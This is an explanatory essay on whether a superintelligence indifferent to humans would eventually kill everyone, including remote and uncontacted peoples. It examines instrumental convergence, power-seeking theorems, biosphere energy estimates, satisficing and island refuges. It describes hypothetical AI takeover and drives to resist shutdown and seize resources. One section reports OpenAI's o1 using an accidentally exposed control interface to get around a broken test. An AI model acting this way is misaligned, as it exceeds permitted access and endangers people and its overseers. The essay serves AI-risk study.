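# Would a superintelligence indifferent to humans eventually kill everyone, including isolated populations?

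## What exactly is the question, and what is the argument for extinction?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for years over what would happen to people if an AI far more capable than humanity took control of the world and placed no value on human life. One answer is that it would eventually kill everyone, including people in remote places who threaten nobody, because it would use the land, air and sunlight they need for other purposes. This is a claim about what such an AI would do, and how likely anyone is to build one is a separate question.

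A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, planning and engineering. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then far surpass human intelligence. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the subject for two decades, includes economic and military capacities in the definition. Those capacities matter here because a system that could only prove theorems could not use up a planet's resources.

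Writers on the subject say that such an AI has goals in a fairly minimal sense. MIRI says an AI shows goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, because it plays towards a win whatever its opponent does. A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, as Stockfish pursues a win. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps to reach another goal. Stockfish captures a rook because the capture makes winning more likely, and it will give up its own queen if that does too.

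The orthogonality thesis is the view that high intelligence can serve almost any terminal goal, so an AI does not become kind to people just by becoming more intelligent. The standard example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only terminal goal is to make more paperclips. When MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky presented the thesis to the economist Bryan Caplan, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge.

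Takeover means that AIs acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power on Earth. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI-safety research group Redwood Research, uses a narrower definition. It excludes cases in which a group of humans controls the AIs, and cases in which the AIs paid people for their power and largely kept their side of the deal.

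### Indifference, hostility and slight care

An indifferent AI places no intrinsic value, positive or negative, on human survival. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' obligations to regulate AI, compares the extinction that might follow to the daily slaughter of insects on freeways. Drivers have no hostility toward the insects but do not brake to avoid killing them.

An AI is hostile if human death or harm is one of its terminal goals. Such an AI might search an island it had no other use for, just to kill anyone living there. An indifferent AI could also kill people deliberately, but only as a means to some other goal, for example because they might interfere with its work.

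Slight care means being willing to use a tiny share of all resources, such as a billionth, to keep people alive. An AI that built a sealed habitat for the survivors and otherwise did as it pleased with the planet would show slight care. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than devoting one per cent of the pantry to apples. Likewise, an AI with a faint liking for humans would always choose a galaxy it could colonise over preserving Earth, if it had to give up one for the other. Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference, and that by slight caring he meant actual willingness to give up the billionth. An AI that would rather people lived, but would give up nothing to bring it about, therefore behaves like an indifferent one whenever sparing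 people requires any sacrifice.

### What counts as everyone dying

After a takeover, at least four different things could become of the people then alive:

- Every human dies. This is extinction in the strict sense.
- Some people live on because the AI has overlooked them or has no reason to deal with them, say on a small island.
- The AI keeps some people alive deliberately, in captivity or in a shelter. Greenblatt imagines an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the rest of the biosphere while people survive inside such a refuge.
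- The AI scans people's brains and keeps only the digital copies, and no living human body remains.

Even a wholly indifferent AI could leave an overlooked remnant of humanity alive for as long as its industry left somewhere to live, because doing so would take no effort. But someone has to build and run shelters and digital archives, and an AI would do that only if it cared at least slightly about humans or had an instrumental reason.

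People who write about extinction disagree over which of these outcomes the word covers, most sharply over digital copies. Greenblatt counts a copied person as dead unless that person agreed to the copying or would accept it on reflection. He also counts people as dead if their brains are rewired, without informed consent, in a way that makes them extremely different people. Nate Soares of MIRI, in the discussion under his post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he groups such possibilities with exotic afterlives and sees no need to mention them each time he warns that people will die.

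The answer also depends on the population threshold and the deadline. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate prediction, to estimate threats to humanity and debate their estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the initial results. The organisers counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, even if some people survived, as the blog Astral Codex Ten noted in *The Extinction Tournament*. Their questions ran no later than 2100. Greenblatt counts only the death of every human, caused by the takeover and within 300 years of it. He makes an exception for people who make an informed choice to die out.

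Suppose an AI takes over in 2060, and by 2100 the only people left are 3,000 islanders. That counts as extinction under the tournament's rule, but not under Greenblatt's unless the consequences of the takeover kill the islanders by 2360. If instead 20,000 people are alive in 2100 and the AI's expanding industry kills the last of their descendants in 2200, that counts as survival under the tournament's rule and extinction under Greenblatt's. If a remnant survived for a thousand years before the AI's industry reached it, that would count as survival under both rules, even though an indifferent AI would *eventually* have killed everyone.

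"Existential risk" is an even wider term. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, it covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If humanity were confined to a shelter forever, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone inside were healthy.

### The argument in five premises

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In the surrounding passage, he supposes that the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules, and can rearrange the matter of the whole solar system unopposed. Soares expanded the argument into a series of objections and replies, and said he was not claiming to add anything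 new.

Neither text discusses people in remote places at length. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, addresses them directly in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*. It responds to participants in the forecasting tournament who had argued that many people live in harsh and isolated regions, that a nuclear or biological attack might miss them, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. The article grants that the AI might not see these people as a threat, but says the side effects of its industrial growth would kill them. A blast radius limits a nuclear explosion and antibodies can limit a pandemic, but an industrial civilisation could keep growing until it ran up against the amount of matter and energy in the solar system. By then, on this account, Earth would be uninhabitable for humans.

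Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The AI holds effectively all power.
2. It is indifferent to human survival.
3. More matter and energy always serve its goals better.
4. Using matter and energy on that scale destroys the conditions for human life everywhere.
5. Nothing else gives the AI a reason to stop.

The conclusion follows from the premises. An AI that always gains from more matter and energy will keep taking them unless it is held back by opponents, its own regard for people, or some further advantage in leaving people alone. The premises exclude all three, so the AI keeps taking resources until there is nowhere left to live. People on remote islands die along with people in cities, even if the AI never paid them any attention. The argument also assumes that the AI acts competently on its reasons, which is more or less part of the definition of superintelligence.

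It needs every one of the premises, because giving up any of them opens a way for people to survive:

- If governments or rival AIs can still punish it, the AI may find that killing people costs more than it gains.
- If it cares slightly, it may pay for a shelter.
- If its goals can be satisfied, it may stop growing early. Greenblatt mentions AIs that simply dislike change, though he adds that where several AIs share power, one that wants rapid expansion is enough unless the others prevent it.
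- If its industry leaves some part of Earth habitable, an overlooked remnant can carry on there. Defenders of the premise point to projects that would leave no such place: *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AIs in need of energy could capture all the Sun's light and leave none for life on Earth.
- If it expects to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, it has an instrumental reason to keep some.

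The last item does not follow from indifference, though it can seem to, which makes it the easiest to overlook. An AI that does not value people for their own sake could still find them useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) predicts that an advanced superintelligence will be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue goals its makers did not intend and will not consider human interests, but argues that "misalignment and vast disparities in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe". The analysis begins with an AI that humans can punish, then weakens the human position step by step. First the AI is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what people produce, then it has no rivals, and in the bleakest case it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. In the earlier cases, even a perfectly indifferent AI could have something to lose by killing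 people.

Spoken versions of the argument tend to skip these steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of people who have discussed AI risk, and finds one pessimistic chain of thought 14 times among 12 speakers. In this chain, AI becomes vastly more capable, pursues goals unrelated to human welfare, and acquires resources along the way. Because most possible goals have no place for humans, it displaces humanity, "causing extinction or catastrophic harm". The chain doesn't address whether habitable places would remain or whether the AI might have some other reason to spare humans. It also doesn't distinguish extinction from catastrophic harm, a difference that matters to an isolated community.

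If one of its premises is false, this argument fails, but that would not make anyone safe. A hostile AI would kill people whether or not it needed their land. Soares gives another reason that does not depend on scarce resources. He argues that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival, so the AI does better to remove the people who could build it. This reason applies much more strongly to a country with chip factories than to a fishing village.

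### The conditional claim and the unconditional one

A person can believe that an indifferent AI with all the power would kill everyone and still reject the claim that AI will kill everyone. Greenblatt, for example, writes that if AIs held effectively all power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to spare them, all humans would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at only around 25 per cent, mainly because he doubts that the AIs would have no motive at all to spare people.

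MIRI makes the unconditional claim. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and its research leadership puts the chance above 90 per cent unless governments step in aggressively and soon. This forecast still depends on someone building the AI, but MIRI predicts what the AI would care about rather than assuming it. Getting from the conditional claim to such a forecast requires estimating how likely a takeover is, and how likely it is that the AI responsible would be wholly indifferent to humans and have no other reason to spare anyone. Someone who was certain of the conditional claim, and who thought there was a one in ten chance that an AI that had taken over would have those motives, would put the risk of extinction by this route at ten per cent after a takeover, plus any risk from hostility or war.

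The two claims are easily confused, as the discussion under Soares's 2023 post shows. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that an AI would gain almost nothing by killing people, so even a tiny preference about them, in either direction, would outweigh the gain. Whether an AI would have such a preference was, he said, "really the crux of the issue", and the post hardly addressed it. He thought an AI might not care at all and might kill people as a side effect of acquiring resources. But he considered other causes of mass death more likely, such as a war between AIs in which each had to grab resources quickly or lose.

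Soares answered that he had set out to explain only why an utterly indifferent AI would kill people, and that Christiano seemed to accept that much. A second critic objected that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly die, and that many listeners took Soares to be saying the same. The critic argued that people care a great deal about whether they and their families will be killed, so a writer who wants to alarm them should get that right, just as climate activists should not say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that his argument could not support that forecast without a further argument that AI is unlikely to care at all. He then added a note at the top of the post explaining which question he was answering.

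Soares was right on the narrow point, since an argument about indifferent AI does not fail just because real AI might not be indifferent. But his readers had some excuse, because the title's question, why "the AI" would kill "us", sounds like it is about the AI that people are going to build. Soares also comments briefly on that AI in the post. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

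After the clarifying note was added, the second critic still disputed the conditional claim itself. The critic accepted that the post had set aside small terminal values that happen to involve humans, but said it had not set aside instrumental reasons to spare them. An AI with no regard for people might still find them useful for trade or science, or might be unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. Because sparing people would take so small a share of resources, the critic argued, very weak reasons of this kind could be enough. Soares, who had discussed trade and decision theory in earlier writing, regarded most of this objection as off-topic.

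## Why would an AI that does not care about people use up what they live on?

The argument's third premise, that more matter and energy always serve the AI's goals better, sounds strange when the goal is as modest as winning at chess. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave what became the standard defence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He used "drive" to mean only a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

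In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that a capable chess robot will resist being switched off because it couldn't play chess while off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He said that space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help with almost any goal, and that the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts to get them. A later text on his website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways of getting resources that others hold.

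The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would need computers, which need metal and electricity. A second computer would let it calculate more digits, and a third would guard against breakdowns. Likewise, an AI that wanted to breed orchids would need land, water and heated greenhouses, and would do better with more of them. Having more than it needs would not hurt an agent, because it can leave what it doesn't use where it is.

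Bostrom thinks there is no good reason to expect an AI to settle for a modest supply of resources, even if it has no peers to compete with for status. People often stop accumulating once they are comfortable, or carry on mainly for status, but an AI with mature technology could turn almost any matter into computers, backup systems or defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Gathering resources would also become easier. Once the AI can build a spacecraft that copies itself from local materials, a single successful launch could in time colonise a large part of the observable universe, so even marginally useful resources would be worth collecting. Bostrom adds, however, that an agent without easy ways of gathering resources may find the effort not worth making, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

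### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent acting step by step. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most discounted reward over time.

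They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

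The main results concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by counting the ways to rearrange rewards among outcomes. Suppose an agent can go left to one place or right to a choice of two, and then stays where it ends up. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three places in six ways, and in four of them the best reward is on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that if the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, the side with more options is optimal in at least as many of these arrangements as the other side.

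Shutdown is an extreme case because it leaves an agent only one possible state. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen for good, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Policies that maximise average reward over unlimited time therefore tend to avoid dying, even though most possible reward functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

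These proofs cover perfectly optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They also give every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, although the paper acknowledges that designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the optimality requirement by studying decision-makers that range from optimal to random, and warned that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal.

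Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents gather resources if they give the far future almost as much weight as the present. They also say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking comes at the expense of others. Their theorems therefore support the claim that a capable agent will usually try to stay switched on and keep its options open, but it takes another argument to show that the agent would use up what people live on.

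### The decision rule

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions and an agent that tries to bring about the best total outcome across all of them. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally. What happens there then matters to the agent only insofar as it affects the resources the agent can take from the region.

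In "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals," Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan within a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent put in and at some point yields extra, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than went into making it. They prove that if such a plan would let the agent achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it could without outside resources, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. The proof is short, and they say that readers who already find Omohundro convincing will think it trivial.

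The theorem guarantees only that the agent will use some of the resources in a region it is indifferent to, not all of them. In the paper's toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent can burn a bit for a unit of energy or spend energy to improve it. If there is enough left to improve elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits in the region it is indifferent to, or all but one, because every bit is equally easy to burn and the energy is always useful. On a real planet, some resources are easy to reach and others would take more effort to extract than they are worth.

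The rule behind all this is simple. An agent takes a resource whenever

gain from using it > cost of taking it + value placed on leaving it alone.

The last term is zero for an indifferent agent and small but positive for an agent that cares slightly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a version for the second case, in which the agent spares a region only if it values doing so at least as much as what it would gain by taking from it. The size of that gain therefore matters a great deal if the agent cares at all. If the agent is completely indifferent, the gain only has to be larger than what the agent uses up to get it.

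### Why "space has more" is no answer

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence would have reason to harvest the biosphere if the biosphere holds more energy than it would take to collect. A common objection is that Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so a superintelligence would mine asteroids and leave people alone. Soares replies that the AI does not have to choose, because it can harvest both the biosphere and larger sources such as the Sun.

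Richer resources elsewhere are a reason for the AI to use what is left on Earth later, but not to spare it permanently. A machine sent to clear a forest could have been mining an asteroid instead, and for a while that might be reason enough to leave the forest alone. The rule already includes this tradeoff, which matters less as industry grows. If clearing the forest yields more resources than it uses, the AI can build more machines with the surplus, so asteroid mining isn't reduced in the long run.

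Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, also argues that an indifferent AI would not spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to $77.18 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault will not send a stranger $77.18 just because he would hardly notice the loss.

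Rich people do give money away, and Yudkowsky says he isn't denying it. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted the cookie. The comparison is about the case where he doesn't want it, and his wealth then makes him very little more likely to buy it. Even if he spent his fortune at random in lots of $77, he would run out before making three billion purchases, and there are far more than three billion things to buy. Similarly, an AI that uses its resources carelessly is still unlikely to use them on us in particular. The analogy shows that the size of the solar system isn't enough to make people safe, which is all that Yudkowsky claims for it. It has no bearing on whether an AI would want to use resources on people.

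### How much is the biosphere worth?

Soares also recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on a square metre, but warned that he had not done the calculation for years. The figure probably comes from his paper with Benson-Tilsen, which attributes to the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas the estimates that each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that the living matter on it contains roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy.

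A census of life makes it possible to check this. In *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants. The rest is arithmetic with round numbers:

- Dry living matter is about half carbon, so the total is about 1.1 trillion tonnes dry.
- A kilogram of dry plant matter releases about 18 million joules when it burns, which gives 2 × 10²² joules for the whole biosphere.
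- Spread over Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, that is about 1.3 × 10⁸ joules per square metre.

So Soares remembered correctly, at least for an average patch of land. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules an hour, so burning all the living matter on Earth would release about as much energy as the whole planet receives from the Sun in 32 hours. This is much less than the ten days for land because the oceans, which cover most of the surface, hold very little living matter, and because about half of the sunlight counted here never reaches the ground. Human bodies account for about 15 seconds of the 32 hours.

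How much the biosphere's energy would help an AI depends on when the AI burns it. Humanity now uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so the biosphere would supply an AI that had just taken over human industry with energy for more than 30 years. An AI that had captured the Sun's whole output would get the same amount in about 50 millionths of a second. Soares suggests that an early boost could still speed up the AI's space probes and let them reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range. Christiano, replying to him, accepted that burning the biosphere might let an AI develop slightly faster, but called the effect a rounding error compared with the time the AI would save by not keeping Earth livable.

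The calculation leaves out the energy needed to cut, dry and haul the fuel. People have long got more energy from wood than they spent gathering it, so dense forest would easily be worth burning. Thin tundra scrub or plankton scattered through the sea might not be, and an AI that wanted only fuel could reasonably leave them alone. But an average patch of land receives as much energy from the Sun about every ten days as the living matter on it contains. An AI that covers the land with solar collectors therefore gets far more energy in a year than one that burns the trees and leaves, and the trees die in both cases. The danger to people in a remote valley depends less on the fuel around them than on how much of Earth's surface the AI's industry would occupy or spoil.

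Using up the biosphere would therefore benefit an AI, though a mature superintelligence would gain extremely little from it. This supports Christiano's point that even a tiny preference about people would outweigh the gain, but a wholly indifferent AI has no such preference.

### Goals that can be satisfied

The rule depends on the AI always having more to gain, but some goals seem to be ones that can be fully achieved. An AI that has to make 32 paperclips, another of Bostrom's examples, would appear to be finished after the thirty-second.

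Bostrom replies that an AI maximising the probability that 32 good paperclips exist could always do more to reduce its remaining doubt. It could count them again, test the counting equipment, then build a better laboratory to check those tests. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI still has no reason to stop. Bostrom says this holds only if further checks don't require the AI to give up anything it cares about. It also holds only for a maximiser. A satisficer, which accepts any plan that passes some threshold, would stop once it was, for example, 99.9 per cent sure. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea of satisficing to Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1956 that agents might settle for good enough.

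Yudkowsky has several answers to the objection that an AI might be a satisficer, meaning one that stops once it has achieved enough. The one he calls shallow is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Firms want systems that solve hard problems, so they will keep training until they have one that does not give up easily. This seems right about which AIs people will build, but it is less convincing about what happens after a takeover, because by then no company could replace an AI that has stopped expanding. An AI might seize control to secure some limited goal and then have no further use for the planet.

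Yudkowsky's more technical answer is that satisficing may not last, because a satisficer "might" build a maximiser as a way to reach its threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also call building a powerful goal-directed sub-agent a "surefire way" to satisfice. But these arguments show only that a satisficer could build a maximiser. By definition, it is content with any adequate plan, and making 32 paperclips in a shed is also adequate. Which plan it picks depends on how it searches, and Yudkowsky gives no argument that it would usually pick the maximiser. A maximiser might also be harder to build than a shed and more likely to go wrong.

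Yudkowsky's argument about mixtures of goals is stronger. Training may leave an AI with a hundred different goals, none of them planned. If 99 can be satisfied but one always gains a little from extra energy, the AI as a whole always gains a little from extra energy. Yudkowsky thinks at least one such goal is probable, partly because a goal covering everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with limits built in. He doesn't show this either, but the structure of the argument is sound, because the AI stops growing only if every goal it has allows it to stop.

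Bounded utility, a cap on how much value the AI can assign to any outcome, does little to protect people from an AI that does not care about them at all, though people sometimes propose it as a remedy. Suppose the value of *n* paperclips is 1 − 1/*n*. The total never reaches 1, but the millionth paperclip still adds something, so an indifferent AI would make it if doing so would lose less value elsewhere. The cap does protect people from an AI that cares about them slightly, because the gain from each additional paperclip shrinks and the AI would soon reach the point where another one was not worth a life.

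### Goals limited in space or time

Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about what happens in one place would have reason to gather resources from elsewhere. It could use the resources of other star systems to compute better ways of arranging that place, or to build stronger defences around it. An AI that cared only about a crater on the Moon, for example, could use Earth's metals to guard it.

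Limits in time are harder to assess. Many models of choice discount the future, so that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. Even strong discounting need not end an AI's interest in expansion, because, as Bostrom notes, it shrinks future costs as well as future benefits. If launching a probe is worthwhile today, launching a similar probe in a hundred million years is also worthwhile as judged today, though both its cost and its benefit look tiny.

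Discounting does matter when the benefits of a project come long after the work. A very impatient AI might never launch a probe that would bring no benefit for a thousand years. This would not protect people on Earth, since the same impatience favours whatever is close by and quick to use. Christiano lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people, because such an AI would not want to delay its expansion for their sake. For people to be safe, the AI's goal would need something more like a hard deadline. An AI that cares only about chess games finished by Friday has no motive to do anything on Saturday, and it would be unlikely to begin an industrial project that takes decades.

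### What philosophers doubt

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the literature conflates three claims of very different strength: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

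He applies this to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, where the agent strips the human region only if it gives that region little weight. He sees no reason why designers would not set the weight high. He also objects that such models represent the thinking of an AI clever enough to defeat humanity with tools too crude for human psychology. He calls it "plausible, but not especially novel" that an AI with no preferences about people would strip their region whenever it gained by doing so, and compares this to how he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare.

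Thorstad mostly disputes the forecast that real AIs will disempower people, and he accepts the conditional claim almost in passing. His bank example works because he has other values that outweigh the money. A wholly indifferent AI may also have other values, but by definition none of them concerns whether people survive.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's work on "instrumental divergence" weakens any claim that *most possible goals* lead to unlimited growth as a matter of logic. As Thorstad summarises the results, if one assumes little about how designers choose an AI's goals, they show only that the AI will lean towards keeping its options open, preserving its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. They don't show that it will lean towards acquiring resources. This fits what Turner and colleagues were able to prove.

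It is less clear how much this weakens the case against an indifferent superintelligence. Resources help agents with many different goals keep their options open and guard against bad luck, and an AI that already holds all the power can get them with little effort. But this argument relies on facts about engineering and the effort required, which don't follow from the idea of a rational agent alone. The third premise is best read as a plausible generalisation about capable agents with open-ended goals. It has exceptions, and nobody knows how common they would be.

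### What AI agents have shown so far

MIRI expects more capable AI systems to be more persistent, because a system can finish a long task in a world full of surprises only if it keeps finding ways around obstacles. On this view, a system that has learned to get past a broken tool may also try to get past a person who stands in the way. Recent AI systems offer some evidence about persistence.

Yudkowsky's example is from 2024, when OpenAI was testing its model o1 on a security exercise that required it to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A fault in the test equipment kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a fresh copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

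Before taking that route, the model had briefly tried to repair the broken copy. OpenAI wrote, in an account Yudkowsky quotes, that the test infrastructure stayed secure despite the mistake. Yudkowsky traces the behaviour to training, in which OpenAI rewarded reasoning that ended in correct answers and o1 learned to notice errors, back up and look for other routes. He doubts that an equally simple version of the model could answer hard questions this way but give up on a broken program. MIRI likewise describes o1 as more tenacious than earlier models.

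This behaviour fits the decision rule. The model used access that nobody had meant to give it because that access was useful for something else, and it needed no malice towards OpenAI. This also makes it harder to believe that AIs will be easygoing by default. But the agents' aims appear to have been tied to a test. Breaking into a server to improve a score does not show that an agent would keep taking servers after the score was settled, and the third premise requires an AI that goes on acquiring resources indefinitely. The break-in also does not show whether the agents were wholly indifferent to the people affected or cared a little but gave the test more weight. A later system, trained by other methods and with no one left to stop it, could differ from them in either direction.

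## Could isolated people escape the takeover itself?

An AI that wanted all of Earth's resources would first have to take control of them, and that could kill a great many people. It might fight a war, release a disease, or cut off the food and fuel that cities depend on. People in remote places could survive this, at least for a time, if they can manage without the outside world and nobody comes looking for them.

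### Who is isolated today

Uncontacted peoples are Indigenous groups that avoid lasting contact with the rest of the world. Survival International, a London-based Indigenous rights group, counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries, mainly around the Amazon (Associated Press, in PBS News' *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*, 2025). It describes them as self-sufficient and says they deliberately refuse contact and thrive when others respect their rights (findings quoted in Popular Science's *Half of all uncontacted Indigenous tribes may disappear by 2036*).

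The best-known are the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel, a forested island in the Andaman Sea. India's government estimates their number at 50, according to *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe*, an AFP report in Arab News. *Inde* (2026), AFP's French report on Boursorama, gives 50 to 150. Nobody has ever counted them properly. The official figures of 39 for 2001 and 15 for 2011 cover only the people the counters happened to see, as the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi explains in *சென்டினல் தீவில் மக்களை எப்படி கணக்கெடுப்பது?*.

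The Sentinelese live only two hours by boat from the main island of their archipelago, whose capital has more than 100,000 inhabitants. They keep visitors away with bows and arrows, which they used to kill an American missionary in 2018, and India forbids anyone to come within five kilometres of their island. AFP reports that poachers have broken this ban, and that an American landed on the island for five minutes in 2025.

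Early in a takeover, the danger to the Sentinelese might come from other humans fleeing it. A takeover that brought down the Indian state would also end the police patrols. If food then stopped arriving in the Andaman capital, some of its people would probably leave by boat, carrying their infections with them. Survival International says that diseases from outside helped to reduce the Great Andamanese, who live on neighbouring islands, by as much as 99 per cent. Ordinary influenza could be as deadly to the Sentinelese as an engineered virus would be to people elsewhere.

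Uncontacted peoples already face something like indifferent expansion. Logging, mining and drilling for oil and gas threaten 90 per cent of the groups, according to the Survival International study described in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). Most of the companies presumably want timber, metal or fuel and don't want anyone to die. Survival International expects half the groups to disappear within a decade unless governments do more, though as a campaigning body it has a reason to stress the danger. Where groups have survived, it is partly because some governments keep outsiders away, which is a real example of slight care.

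Isolated people can also lose their self-sufficiency. Manish Chandi, a researcher who spent decades with the tribes of the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, blames illegal fishing, huge building projects and badly informed welfare policies for undermining theirs (Mongabay, *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar*, 2026). People who have come to rely on deliveries are less able to cope without them than their grandparents were.

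Other isolated people depend on the outside world to very different degrees:

- Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic, has fewer than 250 inhabitants and no airport, and the nearest inhabited land is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The islanders fish, grow potatoes and keep cattle and sheep. Ships bring their diesel, medicines and machine parts. Without the ships they would be poorer and sicker, but they would probably eat.
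- Antarctic research stations house roughly 1,000 people in winter and several times as many in summer. The winter crew at the South Pole goes for months without a scheduled flight. All the fuel and nearly all the food come from outside, so a station could sit out a short disaster but not a permanent one.
- A submarine that carries nuclear missiles has a crew of around 150. Its reactor can run for years and it makes its own air and fresh water, but it typically sails with about three months' food.
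- Bunkers vary a great deal. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population, though planners intended them for short stays. A rich owner might store food for several years and would still need spare filters, medicine and, in the end, a field to plant.

The people best isolated from a disaster are mostly those who depend most on outside supplies. A submarine crew could avoid a plague entirely while at sea, then have to come ashore among its victims when supplies ran out. The Sentinelese need no outside supplies, but only a short stretch of water separates them from a plague.

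### Islands as refuges

Researchers have studied which places would do best in a global catastrophe. In 2020 the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, using factors such as population, location, resources and social stability. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and Iceland. In later work on nuclear winter, the long darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause, they added the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. New Zealand grows far more food than it eats, but they found that its energy supply would be precarious without trade and that it makes too few of the essential parts its economy needs.

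There is some historical evidence that islands can keep a disease out. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa turned ships away, and the territory recorded no deaths from the influenza pandemic. Nearby Western Samoa let a ship land and lost about a fifth of its people.

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019), Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green argue that Earth has so many islands, in such different conditions, that one of them might well escape any given catastrophe. They suggest improving the odds with bunkers and island-based submarines, and they warn about tsunamis and diseases that birds carry.

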